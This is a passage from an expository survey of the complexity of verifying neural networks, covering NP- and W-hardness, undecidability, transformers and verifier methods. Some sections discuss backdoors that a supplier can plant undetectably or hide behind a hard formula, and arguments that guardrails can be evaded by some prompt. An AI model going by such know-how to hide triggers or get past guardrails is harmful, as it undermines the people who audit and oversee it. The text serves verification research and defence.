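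Problems that are at least as hard as the clique problem in this sense are W[1]-hard, and the classes W[2], W[3] and so on are believed to be harder still. For a network with h hidden layers, checking whether the output can be positive is W[h]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. Depth alone can also make verification hard, since the same problem is NP-hard with only one input if the number of layers is unlimited. This is because each layer can multiply the number of straight stretches in the network's output along a line, as it did for the alternating data points.

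These results also imply that verification would not be fast for every network, even if the inputs lay near a surface with few dimensions and the verifier could describe that surface exactly. This weakens the argument that photographs are easier to handle because they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels.

### Random noise on the weights

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, takes exponential time on some specially constructed problems but is usually fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains the difference by showing that small random changes to the numbers in a problem destroy the structure that makes it hard. Small changes to a neural network's weights could likewise make it easier to check if the hard cases depended on exact relationships between weights.

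*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that this explanation doesn't work for every network. An adversary first chooses a network. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise and is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded. A verifier counts as efficient if its expected running time is polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and the inverse of the noise level. No sound and complete verifier is efficient for all starting networks unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This holds even for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs.

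Soltanalian's proof requires a larger gap between outputs than Wurm's encoding provides. The output of Wurm's encoding is m if all the clauses can be true and at most m − 1 otherwise, so noise in thousands of weights could erase the difference. Soltanalian uses Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which every assignment makes at least 10% of the clauses false.

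Suppose the formula has 6,000 clauses. Soltanalian's network uses four ReLUs per clause and has a maximum output of 2,000 if the formula has a solution. If every assignment makes at least 600 clauses false, the maximum is at most 1,800. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever exceeds 1,900 can therefore distinguish the two cases. The noise would have to shift the output by at least 100 to change the correct answer, but its average effect is at most about 54. The chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8) for m clauses, which is negligible when m is 6,000.

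### Detecting a backdoor

A network with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels that forces the network to choose a particular class whatever the rest of the picture shows. To rule out a backdoor, a verifier has to decide, for every possible trigger, whether that trigger works on every input.

For example, suppose the attacker can set a and c in the 17-node network to 0 or 1 and wants the answer to be "unsolved" whatever b is. There are four possible triggers. If c is 1, both clauses are true. If c is 0, both clauses are true whenever b is the opposite of a. Each of the four fails for some value of b, so the network has no trigger of this kind.

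A grey trigger patch of 5 × 5 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10⁶⁰ possible settings, and each one requires a check similar to a robustness check. Wurm proves that detecting such triggers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each patch value comes from a finite list. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that theorists believe get harder at each level. If they are right, no algorithm can always detect triggers with a polynomial number of robustness checks.

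Wurm's proof depends on the finite list of values. If fractions were allowed in the example, the attacker could set a and c to ½. The signals for a and c would then be zero, so the first clause would depend only on B and the second only on B′. At most one of these is above zero, so the output could never exceed 1 and the attack would work for every b. The proof therefore doesn't apply to triggers with arbitrary real values, and nobody knows whether detecting them is equally hard. Digital images do have a finite list of values.

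The definition is strict because it requires the trigger to work on every input in the chosen set. A real attacker might need the trigger to work on only 95% of photographs, so a network could pass Wurm's test and still have a dangerous backdoor. Wurm's theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, and Wurm compares it with a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues about a particular way of planting backdoors. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one.

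### Allowing for faults in the weights

Radiation or a deliberate attack can change the weights in a computer's memory, and analogue hardware never stores them exactly. A careful verifier might therefore have to consider every combination of weights within given ranges, as well as every input.

A network that multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂ has the output w₂w₁x. This is a linear function of x when the weights are fixed, as they are after training, but if the weights can vary, it contains a product of unknowns and linear programming no longer applies.

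Wurm studies networks whose neurons all pass their values through unchanged, without a ReLU. With fixed weights, every verification problem previously studied for these networks is in P. With uncertain weights, verification becomes ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even if each weight can vary only within a tiny range that shrinks as the network grows. The class ∃ℝ contains NP and is probably larger. One difficulty is that the only solutions may be irrational, like √2, so a program can't write one down as a fraction and check it. Finding the best weights for a ReLU network is also ∃ℝ-complete, because training also involves products of unknown weights and neuron values.

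The result fits analogue hardware best. Digital memory can store only finitely many values for each weight, so a short proof can list the faulty weights and the neurons that are on. Deciding whether some fault leads to a forbidden output is then back in NP, though still hard. Soltanalian's theorem instead concerns a verifier that checks a network after random noise has changed its weights once.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

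NP-hardness doesn't determine how much time a problem needs, because an algorithm can take more than polynomial time and still be much faster than trying every possibility. For more precise estimates, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed ε > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time 2^(εn).

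OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026 with algorithms that their AI models had found. Lance Fortnow covered the news that week in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog that he writes with Bill Gasarch, Fortnow and Gasarch's *Computational Complexity*. Anthropic's paper is called "A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT", where o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

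2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The saving is tiny for any formula a person could write down. If we ignore the unknown constant and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables. It falls to 0.5n only at 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, called the refutation "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Anthropic's paper also states that the result has no implications for solving formulas in practice, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report.

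The refutation leaves P versus NP open and doesn't affect any of the NP-hardness results. But it removes the support for one claim about verification, made by Froese and colleagues on September 3, less than two months earlier, that going through a network's regions one by one is essentially optimal. Their argument used ETH to show that finding a clique of size k takes time n raised to a power proportional to k. Because the number of inputs in their network, d, is proportional to k, verification would need time n raised to a power proportional to d.

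The W-hardness results rest on a different assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* explains that ETH implies this assumption, but that refuting ETH does not refute it. Refuting ETH does refute a similar conjecture about M[1], a class contained in W[1]. FPT ≠ W[1] still rules out an algorithm whose running time depends on d only through a separate multiplier, but it restricts the exponent less than ETH does. For example, it doesn't exclude a verifier whose running time grows as n^(√d). With 100 inputs, that would be n¹⁰ instead of n¹⁰⁰.

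Stefan Szeider has proposed a new assumption that would restore the stronger claim. Under this assumption, when a graph's points are arranged in a k × k grid, no algorithm can find a clique with one point from each row much faster than by trying all kᵏ choices. According to Molter, this would again imply that finding a clique of size k in a graph of n points takes time n raised to a power proportional to k. Brunner and colleagues note that a recent faster algorithm for cliques doesn't contradict the assumption, because it improves only a constant in the exponent. But the assumption is new, and researchers had trusted even ETH for 27 years.

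Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that run in time 2^(L^c) for a formula of length L, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are far from this fast. Brunner and colleagues also prove a general rule for transferring this limit to other problems. Wurm's encoding needs only 4n + 2m + 1 nodes, so the rule applies with almost no loss. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no sound and complete verifier can handle every network with N nodes in time 2^(N^c) for any fixed c below 1. For verification, this is nearly as strong as the limit ETH used to give.

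### Worst cases and trained networks

All these theorems concern the worst case, and the networks in their proofs are built from logical formulas instead of being trained on data. Soltanalian says the theorem isn't a claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases, and the theorems give no way to estimate how many trained networks are easy to verify.

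Even the 17-node network is easy to verify around some inputs. Around (½, ½, ½) at radius ½, eight of its nodes can switch between on and off, so there are up to 256 patterns to consider. Around (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), no node switches at any radius up to 0.2. The output there is 2(a − b), which is 1 at the centre and at most 1 + 4r within radius r. This bound proves that the answer stays "unsolved" at every radius below 0.125. A large network can also be easy to verify if the radius is small enough to leave most neurons in the same state.

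Some evidence also suggests that real networks have fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved that, with random starting weights, the average number of patterns is at most roughly the total number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers there are. In their experiments, the number stayed near this level during training. Depth is therefore less of a problem than the worst case suggests, but searching through all the patterns is still impractical for images. With 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the limit is a number with thousands of digits. A low average also doesn't guarantee that a particular network is easy to verify, and in competitions between verifiers, some sets of networks have been much harder to verify than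 others.

The worst case matters more if the person checking the network didn't train it. A supplier could encode a formula in the network that only the supplier knows how to solve, and make the network misbehave only near the solution. A complete verifier would have to solve the formula to find the fault. NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that such a formula is easy to create, because it concerns the hardest formulas, not those built around a solution chosen in advance. But modern cryptography depends on people being able to create hard problems whose solutions they already know. A company that trains its own network can choose an architecture and a training method that make the network easier to verify.

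## When is verification impossible rather than slow?

Given unlimited time, an algorithm could settle every ReLU verification question discussed so far. Some other yes-or-no problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm always stops with the right answer, even with no limit on its running time.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. D then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. If we give D its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop, so H can't exist.

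Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none do. One such property is "never outputs FIRE". For any program P and input w, we can write a new program that silently runs P on w and outputs FIRE if P stops. The new program has the property if and only if P runs forever on w. A verifier that could check the property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem.

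Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program whose only instruction is to output OK never outputs FIRE. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, meets its specification. Still, people sometimes quote the theorem as though it made each individual AI system unverifiable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for instance, describes verifying a fixed AGI (a system with unlimited ability to learn) as "blocked by Rice's Theorem".

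The same paper uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that finite hardware doesn't help. According to that theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether some finite structure makes it true. But the theorem depends on there being no limit on the structure's size. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can in principle check them all.

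The limit for individual programs is narrower. For any fixed set of sound axioms, some programs run forever, but no proof from those axioms shows that they do. Otherwise, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching for a proof that it never stops.

### Why ReLU networks are always decidable

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to feedforward ReLU networks, because they have no loops and can't simulate every program. They accept infinitely many inputs, but they have finitely many linear pieces, and a verifier can check each piece. The network g from the first section, for example, has two pieces, which meet where x₁ equals x₂.

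Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that an algorithm can decide much more complicated properties too. These properties can combine linear comparisons using "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". This is enough to state that a small network always gives the same class as a large one, or that a loan decision never depends on the applicant's gender.

The algorithm replaces each neuron with input z and output y by the statement "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". It treats real numbers as endless strings of binary digits and builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that reads the strings digit by digit. Such a machine can check addition because it only has to keep track of the carry. The algorithm combines the machines for the parts of the property into one machine for the whole, and the property is true exactly if that machine accepts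 at least one string. An algorithm can always check whether it does, but each "not" in the property can make the machine exponentially larger, so the method would be far too slow for large networks.

Somebody also has to be able to write the property down. Bollig points out that defining when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network.

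### Smooth activations and Tarski's question

Networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), don't have linear pieces to check. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logic. He also asked whether this is still true if the statements can include the exponential function, a question that has been open since the 1950s.

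Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification is decidable for a class of neural networks if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. These networks can use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh (a similar curve from −1 to 1) and the rarer NLReLU, which is ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

Half of the proof is short. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, so an algorithm for Tarski's statements could also verify networks. For the other half, Isac and colleagues have to express multiplication and exponentials using only the networks' functions. They start with the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

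ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1),

where σ⁻¹(x) is the number at which the sigmoid equals x, and tanh⁻¹ works the same way. At x = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 − 1.10 + 0.41 = −0.69, which is ln 0.5. Logarithms then provide multiplication, because ln a + ln b = ln(ab).

The second half needs NLReLU for the last term of the formula. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, verification is decidable if Tarski's question has a positive answer, and might be decidable even if the answer is negative. For sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, it is decidable whatever the answer.

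The theory of the real exponential field is probably decidable, meaning that an algorithm could determine whether any first-order statement about real numbers, arithmetic and exponentiation is true. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that this follows from Schanuel's conjecture, which says roughly that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no unexpected polynomial equations. For example, the conjecture implies that no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients links e and π. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) derives decidability from the conjecture in a new way. The conjecture is still unproved, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) had to assume it.

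The open question matters little to an engineer who can accept a small tolerance. Suppose a property fails if the output ever reaches 1. A program that calculates the highest possible output more and more precisely may never determine whether the property holds if that output is exactly 1, but with a fixed tolerance it can stop after finitely many digits. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that, with such a tolerance, deciding which outputs a network can reach is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

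### Networks applied to their own output

A network that steers a vehicle makes repeated decisions, each of which affects its next input. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a network applied repeatedly to its own output can simulate any computer. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that a ReLU network with only four neurons per layer can do this. Their proof also works when the starting points fill a box, as they do in ordinary verification problems.

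The network simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. To store a tape of zeros and ones in a single number, Bournez and colleagues write each zero as the digit 1 and each one as the digit 3, in base 4. The tape 0, 1, 1 becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64, or about 0.484.

The number is between 0.25 and 0.5 if the tape starts with a zero, and between 0.75 and 1 if it starts with a one. Because there is a gap between these ranges, a ReLU network can read the symbol even though its output can't jump. To move along the tape, the network multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read. This gives 15/16, the code for the tape 1, 1.

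The network keeps four numbers between 0 and 1. One stores the tape to the left of the reading position, and another stores the rest of the tape and the machine's internal state. The third holds intermediate results. The fourth is a warning flag that rises above zero when the network reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. The flag is needed because most points in a box don't encode any tape. The forbidden region includes only points where the flag is zero, so an invalid starting point can't cause a false alarm.

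If there is no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether any starting point in one box ever leads to a point in another box, for example whether any permitted starting position leads to a collision. A search will eventually find a collision if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none.

A limit on the number of steps makes the problem decidable. If the verifier's running time is measured against the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete, as hard as checking a single application of the network. Measuring it against the number of digits in the limit is a much stricter standard, since a limit of a million steps has only seven digits, and makes the problem NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NEXP-complete problem, even if P equals NP.

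Bournez and colleagues also construct one fixed network that can simulate any Turing machine, with the starting point determining which one. No algorithm can decide for every starting point whether this network reaches the forbidden region. This doesn't rule out a proof for a particular starting point.

The construction depends on exact arithmetic. Each move along the tape multiplies any error by 4, so a rounding error of 2⁻⁵³, typical of standard 64-bit numbers, grows to ½ after 26 moves. Four 64-bit numbers also have at most 2²⁵⁶ combinations, so every run on a real computer eventually repeats itself. This makes the problem decidable, although nobody could check all 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Bournez and colleagues expect that networks that never move nearby points further apart are easier to verify over many steps, but they haven't proved it.

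### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can in principle read a text of any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given encoder, a transformer that reads a text and outputs a number, accepts at least one text. Many verification tasks, such as checking whether a spam filter could accept a message with every warning sign on a list, include this question.

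| Restriction on the encoder or the text | Can an algorithm always decide? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None, with exact arithmetic | No | Undecidable |
| Number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length | No | Undecidable |
| Limited text length, time measured against the length | Yes | NP-complete |
| Limited text length, time measured against the digits of the length | Yes | NEXP-complete |
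| Fixed number of bits for every calculation | Yes | At least as hard as every problem in NEXP |

The undecidable cases involve encoders that attend only to the positions with the highest score and can represent ever larger position numbers. Sälzer and colleagues prove undecidability by translating an undecidable tiling problem into such an encoder. Logarithmic precision doesn't make the problem decidable, because the number of bits still grows with the text's length. With a fixed number of bits, the codes for positions must eventually repeat, which has a similar effect to limiting the text's length. If the codes repeat regularly, as they commonly do in practice, the problem is in NEXP.

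A deployed transformer has a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so an algorithm could in principle decide what the transformer can output. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 pieces. A verifier can't try them all, so it needs a proof that covers many texts at once.

### A learning problem that the axioms don't settle

"Undecidable" can also mean that a set of axioms neither proves nor disproves a statement. Shai Ben-David and colleagues used the word this way in their 2019 paper *Learnability can be undecidable*. They considered the problem of choosing the advertisements that suit most of a website's visitors without knowing in advance who will visit.

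In the mathematical version, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, and an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many of these numbers. A learner sees a random sample and must name a finite set that contains most of the probability. Is there a learner for which some fixed sample size is enough, whatever the distribution?

With whole numbers instead of real ones, the task is easy. The learner names every whole number from zero up to the largest in the sample. After 99 draws, the chance that the next one is larger than all of them is at most 1%, because each of the 100 draws is equally likely to be the largest. This method fails for real numbers because there are infinitely many between zero and any positive number, so the learner's set would not be finite.

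Whether another method works depends on how many sizes of infinity there are between the whole numbers and the real numbers. If there are none, as the continuum hypothesis holds, the real numbers can be put in an unusual order where the numbers before any given one can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The learner finds the sample point that comes last in this order and looks at the list of numbers before it. It names that point and everything on the list up to the last entry that is also in the sample. This set depends on only two sample points, so after 99 draws the chance that it misses the next one is at most 2%.

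If there are infinitely many sizes in between, no learner succeeds. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics are compatible with either case, so those axioms can't settle whether a learner exists.

The result has little bearing on real software because it allows the learner to be any mathematical function, even one that no program could compute, and assumes the inputs are exact real numbers. If visitors are 64-bit numbers, the learner can return the finite set of all 2⁶⁴ possible values. The difficulty also does not arise in ordinary two-class classification, where a quantity called the VC dimension determines whether learning is possible.

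### The NIST proof about guardrails

Guardrails are filters and rules that companies put around language models to block disallowed requests. In June, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, presented a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* and shows that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt.

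Vassilev (2025), in the preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes a policy that blocks some prompts and a checker that verifies proofs of statements about prompts. In the idealised version, prompts can have any length and infinitely many are unacceptable. Vassilev proves that no checker can verify every true statement about unacceptable prompts. He concludes that some prompts will evade any policy.

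The unverifiable statement is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". There are only finitely many programs up to length n, so the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a prompt, and output it. Apart from a fixed part, the program only has to contain the number n, which takes about 30 binary digits if n is a billion. For large enough n, a program shorter than n would therefore output a prompt that only programs longer than n can output, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used this argument in 1974 to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

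The argument works for that statement, but Vassilev's conclusion about guardrails does not follow from the statement. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Vassilev also defines the unacceptable prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the statement concerns prompts that the policy already stops. A guardrail that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it is a counterexample to the conclusion because it is finite and no prompt gets past it.

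Vassilev's second theorem covers systems with a maximum prompt length. It uses the same kind of statement and has the same gap. Such a system has finitely many prompts, so a complete list of the right decisions would be a perfect guardrail, although nobody could store it.

If a policy forbids exactly those programs that would ever delete a file, Rice's theorem implies that no filter can block all of them and allow every other program. A filter can still block every forbidden program by also blocking some harmless ones. The theorem therefore limits how useful a perfectly safe filter can be, but it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that every filter lets something forbidden through.

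Even if Vassilev's conclusion were correct, it would not identify a prompt that works against a particular deployed system, or show how common such prompts are or how hard they are to find. Tests provide better evidence, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. He recommends searching constantly for new weaknesses, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when they fail. Help Net Security reports that his aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The test results justify this advice without the theorem.

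## What can today's verifiers prove, and where do they stop?

For an ordinary image classifier, verification is always decidable, so the practical obstacle is time, and most verifiers settle for a lower bound on the margin. The network g from the first section is small enough to compare the main methods by hand. It computes

g(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and its exact minimum within largest-coordinate distance 0.5 of (0, 0) is 0.5. This is positive, so g is robust there, but not every method can prove it.

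### Intervals, splitting and triangles

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer. Both inputs of g lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1, and each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The lower bound on g is then 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is too low because it assumes both ReLUs can output 1 at once, which is impossible. At radius r, the bound is 1.5 − 4r, so interval arithmetic certifies g only for radii below 0.375, half the true limit of 0.75.

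This loss builds up from layer to layer in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of a verifier's intermediate bounds with interval bounds for digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds stayed the same in a network with two layers, but changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

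Splitting the problem into two cases makes it easy to find the exact lower bound for g. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU is zero and the first is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1, so g is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds when x₂ is at least x₁.

The triangle relaxation gives it without splitting. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU has a bend in it. The smallest convex region that contains the graph is a triangle, in which the output y satisfies

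y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For both neurons of g, l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper limit is (z + 1)/2. The two outputs are then at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When we add these limits, x₁ and x₂ cancel and leave 1, so g is at least 0.5. Unlike intervals, the triangles keep the connection between the two neurons, because each limit is still a formula in the original inputs.

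A linear program can find the best bound that all the triangles together allow, but this takes too long for a large network. CROWN uses a faster approach called bound propagation. For each neuron that might switch within the radius, it uses one straight line above the ReLU and one below it. Neurons that can't switch need no approximation. CROWN then substitutes the lines from the output back to the input, as we did for g, to get a single linear function whose minimum over the allowed inputs is easy to compute. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to raise the bound.

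### Branch and bound

The triangle relaxation is not always exact. For example, the larger of two inputs is max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The relaxation allows the ReLU term to reach (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so its upper bound on the output is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1). A verifier using only this relaxation therefore can't prove that the output stays below 1.2. If it splits the problem into two cases by the sign of x₁ − x₂, it gets the exact bound of 1.

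Complete verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole set of inputs. If it is positive, the network is robust and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, pick a neuron that might switch, and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases with their own, tighter bounds.
3. Drop every case whose bound is positive and split the others further, until no case remains or one of them yields an input that breaks the property.

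The number of cases can grow exponentially in step 2. If the bounds become positive only after 30 neurons are fixed, there are up to 2³⁰ cases, about a billion, and each further neuron doubles that maximum. Good bounds reduce the number by ending many branches early. But the problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, bounds that are quick to compute can't keep the number of cases small for every network.

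The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, builds the on-off decisions into bound propagation, so that a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of it on the six-layer digit classifier, the search produced 49,888 cases. A newer addition called Clip-and-Verify tightens the bounds of neurons inside the network during the search. According to *Fit-LRP* (2026), it reduced the number of cases by up to 96%. A 96% reduction is 25-fold, which offsets fewer than five levels of a search in which the number of cases doubles at every level.

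### What relaxations cannot prove

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval arithmetic can't prove. They also proved that for any radius below 1, there is a set of points at distance 2 from each other that no network with one hidden layer can classify with interval-provable robustness at that radius. Robust classifiers for these points do exist, such as one that gives each input the label of the nearest point.

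A year earlier, the same three researchers had proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that even its interval bounds are within the tolerance. The two theorems are compatible, though they sound like opposites, because the older one lets us choose a network to suit a given function and tolerance, while in the newer one the network is already fixed when we choose a specification that defeats the method.

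Better relaxations extend what verifiers can prove, but limits remain. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Vechev and two colleagues asked which functions have at least one network that a given relaxation analyses exactly. The triangle relaxation handles more functions of a single input than intervals do. With several inputs, it fails even for simple functions like the maximum of two numbers. No ReLU network for the maximum makes the triangle relaxation exact everywhere, so rewriting the formula above would not fix the problem.

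The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately. A multi-neuron relaxation considers several together, so it can account for the fact that, for example, two neurons are never on at the same time. Mao, Zhang and Vechev published a proof in 2026 that multi-neuron relaxations are also inexact for some networks, even if they use the tightest possible convex region for any fixed number of neurons and layers. They also showed that splitting the inputs into smaller regions can make these relaxations exact, as can adding a polynomial number of ReLU neurons to the network. Adding neurons doesn't make single-neuron relaxations exact.

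These theorems are about exactness, but a verifier needs only a good enough bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better optimisation would let verifiers prove much more. Fast verifiers at the time only approximated the best bound that the triangles allow. Salman and colleagues calculated that bound exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using more than 22 years of processor time. It closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The weakness therefore lay in the triangles rather than the optimisation, and later verifiers improved mainly by branching and by adding constraints that link several neurons.

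### A tighter relaxation

ReLU can also be described exactly without cases: y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0 and y(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains a product, so linear programs can't use it. Semidefinite relaxations introduce a new variable for every product of two neuron values and arrange these variables in a matrix. They then require the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, because a matrix of pairwise products of real numbers never has any.

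The quantities y and y − z are never negative, so their products can't be negative either. Earlier versions left out this condition on the products. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) adds it, which gives a doubly non-negative relaxation. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, this method matched the exact answer 95% of the time. The standard semidefinite relaxation often left a wide gap, which grew as the networks got wider or deeper.

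The networks were tiny because the matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by storing only two columns from which they can rebuild the whole matrix. This makes the calculation much faster for larger networks, but it can stop at a solution that isn't the best one, and its result is then not a valid bound. They therefore run a second calculation to check the first. It never confirmed a wrong solution in their tests, but it is currently as large as the problem they wanted to avoid. They also don't know whether the relaxation stays nearly exact for trained networks. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that a related relaxation is exact, but only under strict conditions, including that each neuron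 shares inputs with at most one other.

### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It replaces the network's answer with a vote: add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the winning class has probability at least p under the noise, the vote can't change within a Euclidean radius of

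σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share p of its area.

An attacker who moves the input by a distance R also moves the noise around it. The proof uses the worst case, in which the noisy copies classified as the winning class are exactly those on one side of a plane, and the attacker moves the input straight towards the other side. The probability of the winning class then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. This stays above one half as long as R is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

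Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. If the network gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same class, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and Φ⁻¹ of that bound is about 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius the method can certify is therefore about 1.9, however robust the vote really is. A million copies would raise it only to about 2.2. Increasing σ raises the limit in proportion, but it also obscures the image, so the network gives the copies the same class less often.

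This method works for networks of almost any size because it only has to run them. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. However, each certificate takes about 100,000 runs of the network and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The certificate also applies to the vote, not the original network, so the deployed system has to take a vote for every input.

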